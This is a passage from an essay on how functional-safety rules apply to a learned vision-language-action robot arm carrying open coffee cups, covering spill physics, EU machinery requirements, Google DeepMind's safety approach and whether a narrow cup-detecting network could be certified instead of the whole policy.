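An emergency stop can even cause a spill. Stopping from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s requires a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². In an upright cup 8 cm wide, this tilts the coffee's surface, raising it by about 1.4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can raise it further. If the coffee is only 1 cm below the rim, it spills. At 0.5 m/s, with the same stopping time, the rise is about 0.7 cm. The manufacturer could therefore limit the arm to half speed whenever it carries a cup, but the safety system would need a way to detect the cup.

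The warehouse could deal with much of this by requiring lids, letting the coffee cool or keeping hot drinks away from the station. The Machinery Regulation requires precautions against falling objects and hot materials, and ranks removing a hazard above adding a detector.

If the warehouse allows open cups and adds no separate protection, only the VLA's behaviour prevents burns. The VLA could be at level D for collisions, because a separate system stops the arm. For spills, it performs a safety function, so level A1 seems more appropriate, and no accepted method exists at that level for a Class III network.

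The rules also give manufacturers a reason to avoid adding learned safety functions. A manufacturer that adds a learned spill detector as a safety function may need a third-party assessment, while one that relies on the VLA's ordinary behaviour may not. The second manufacturer must still reduce the risk, but an outside assessor might never examine how it does so.

### A developer's safety document

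In *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025), Google DeepMind describes a similar division. Its model can connect to controllers specific to each robot, which handle collisions, contact forces and stability. The company trains the model to judge whether an action is safe when hazards depend on the meaning of a scene, and introduced the ASIMOV dataset to measure this ability.

This covers the coffee in principle, but a score on a dataset isn't a failure rate per hour. The result also depends heavily on how a customer sets up the model. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, a later model in the same family, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, rarely declined unsuitable instructions until a more detailed prompt listed the reasons to decline. A safety assessment would have to hold the prompt constant as well as the model's weights.

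### Should the policy itself be certified?

The case for certifying a policy is strongest where no separate system can take over. A humanoid needs its balance controller to avoid falling on people. The VLA in the warehouse chooses how to hold each cup, so assessors who examine only the stop system leave out the component most likely to cause a spill. Separate protection, such as a filter like FEARL's, can also lower the success rate.

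The main argument against it is that assessors would not know what to check the policy against. The guidance adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems with verifying AI. A relay has a short list of correct responses, but nobody can list every correct response to a camera image and a written instruction. The guidance also notes that engineers can't easily separate a learned system's behaviours from one another. Retraining the VLA to hold cups upright may change how it moves near people, so a certificate for the old version wouldn't cover the new one. Trials alone would take too long to establish a failure rate at level d.

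These objections are convincing for a general-purpose VLA that accepts any instruction, but weaker for a narrow learned component, such as a network that only detects whether the gripper holds an open cup. Engineers can stage thousands of cups under different lighting, label each test image, and make the arm move slowly whenever the network's confidence is low. Assessors could certify this detector together with the speed limit it controls, while the VLA remains uncertified. If the detector misses too many cups in testing, the warehouse can still require lids.
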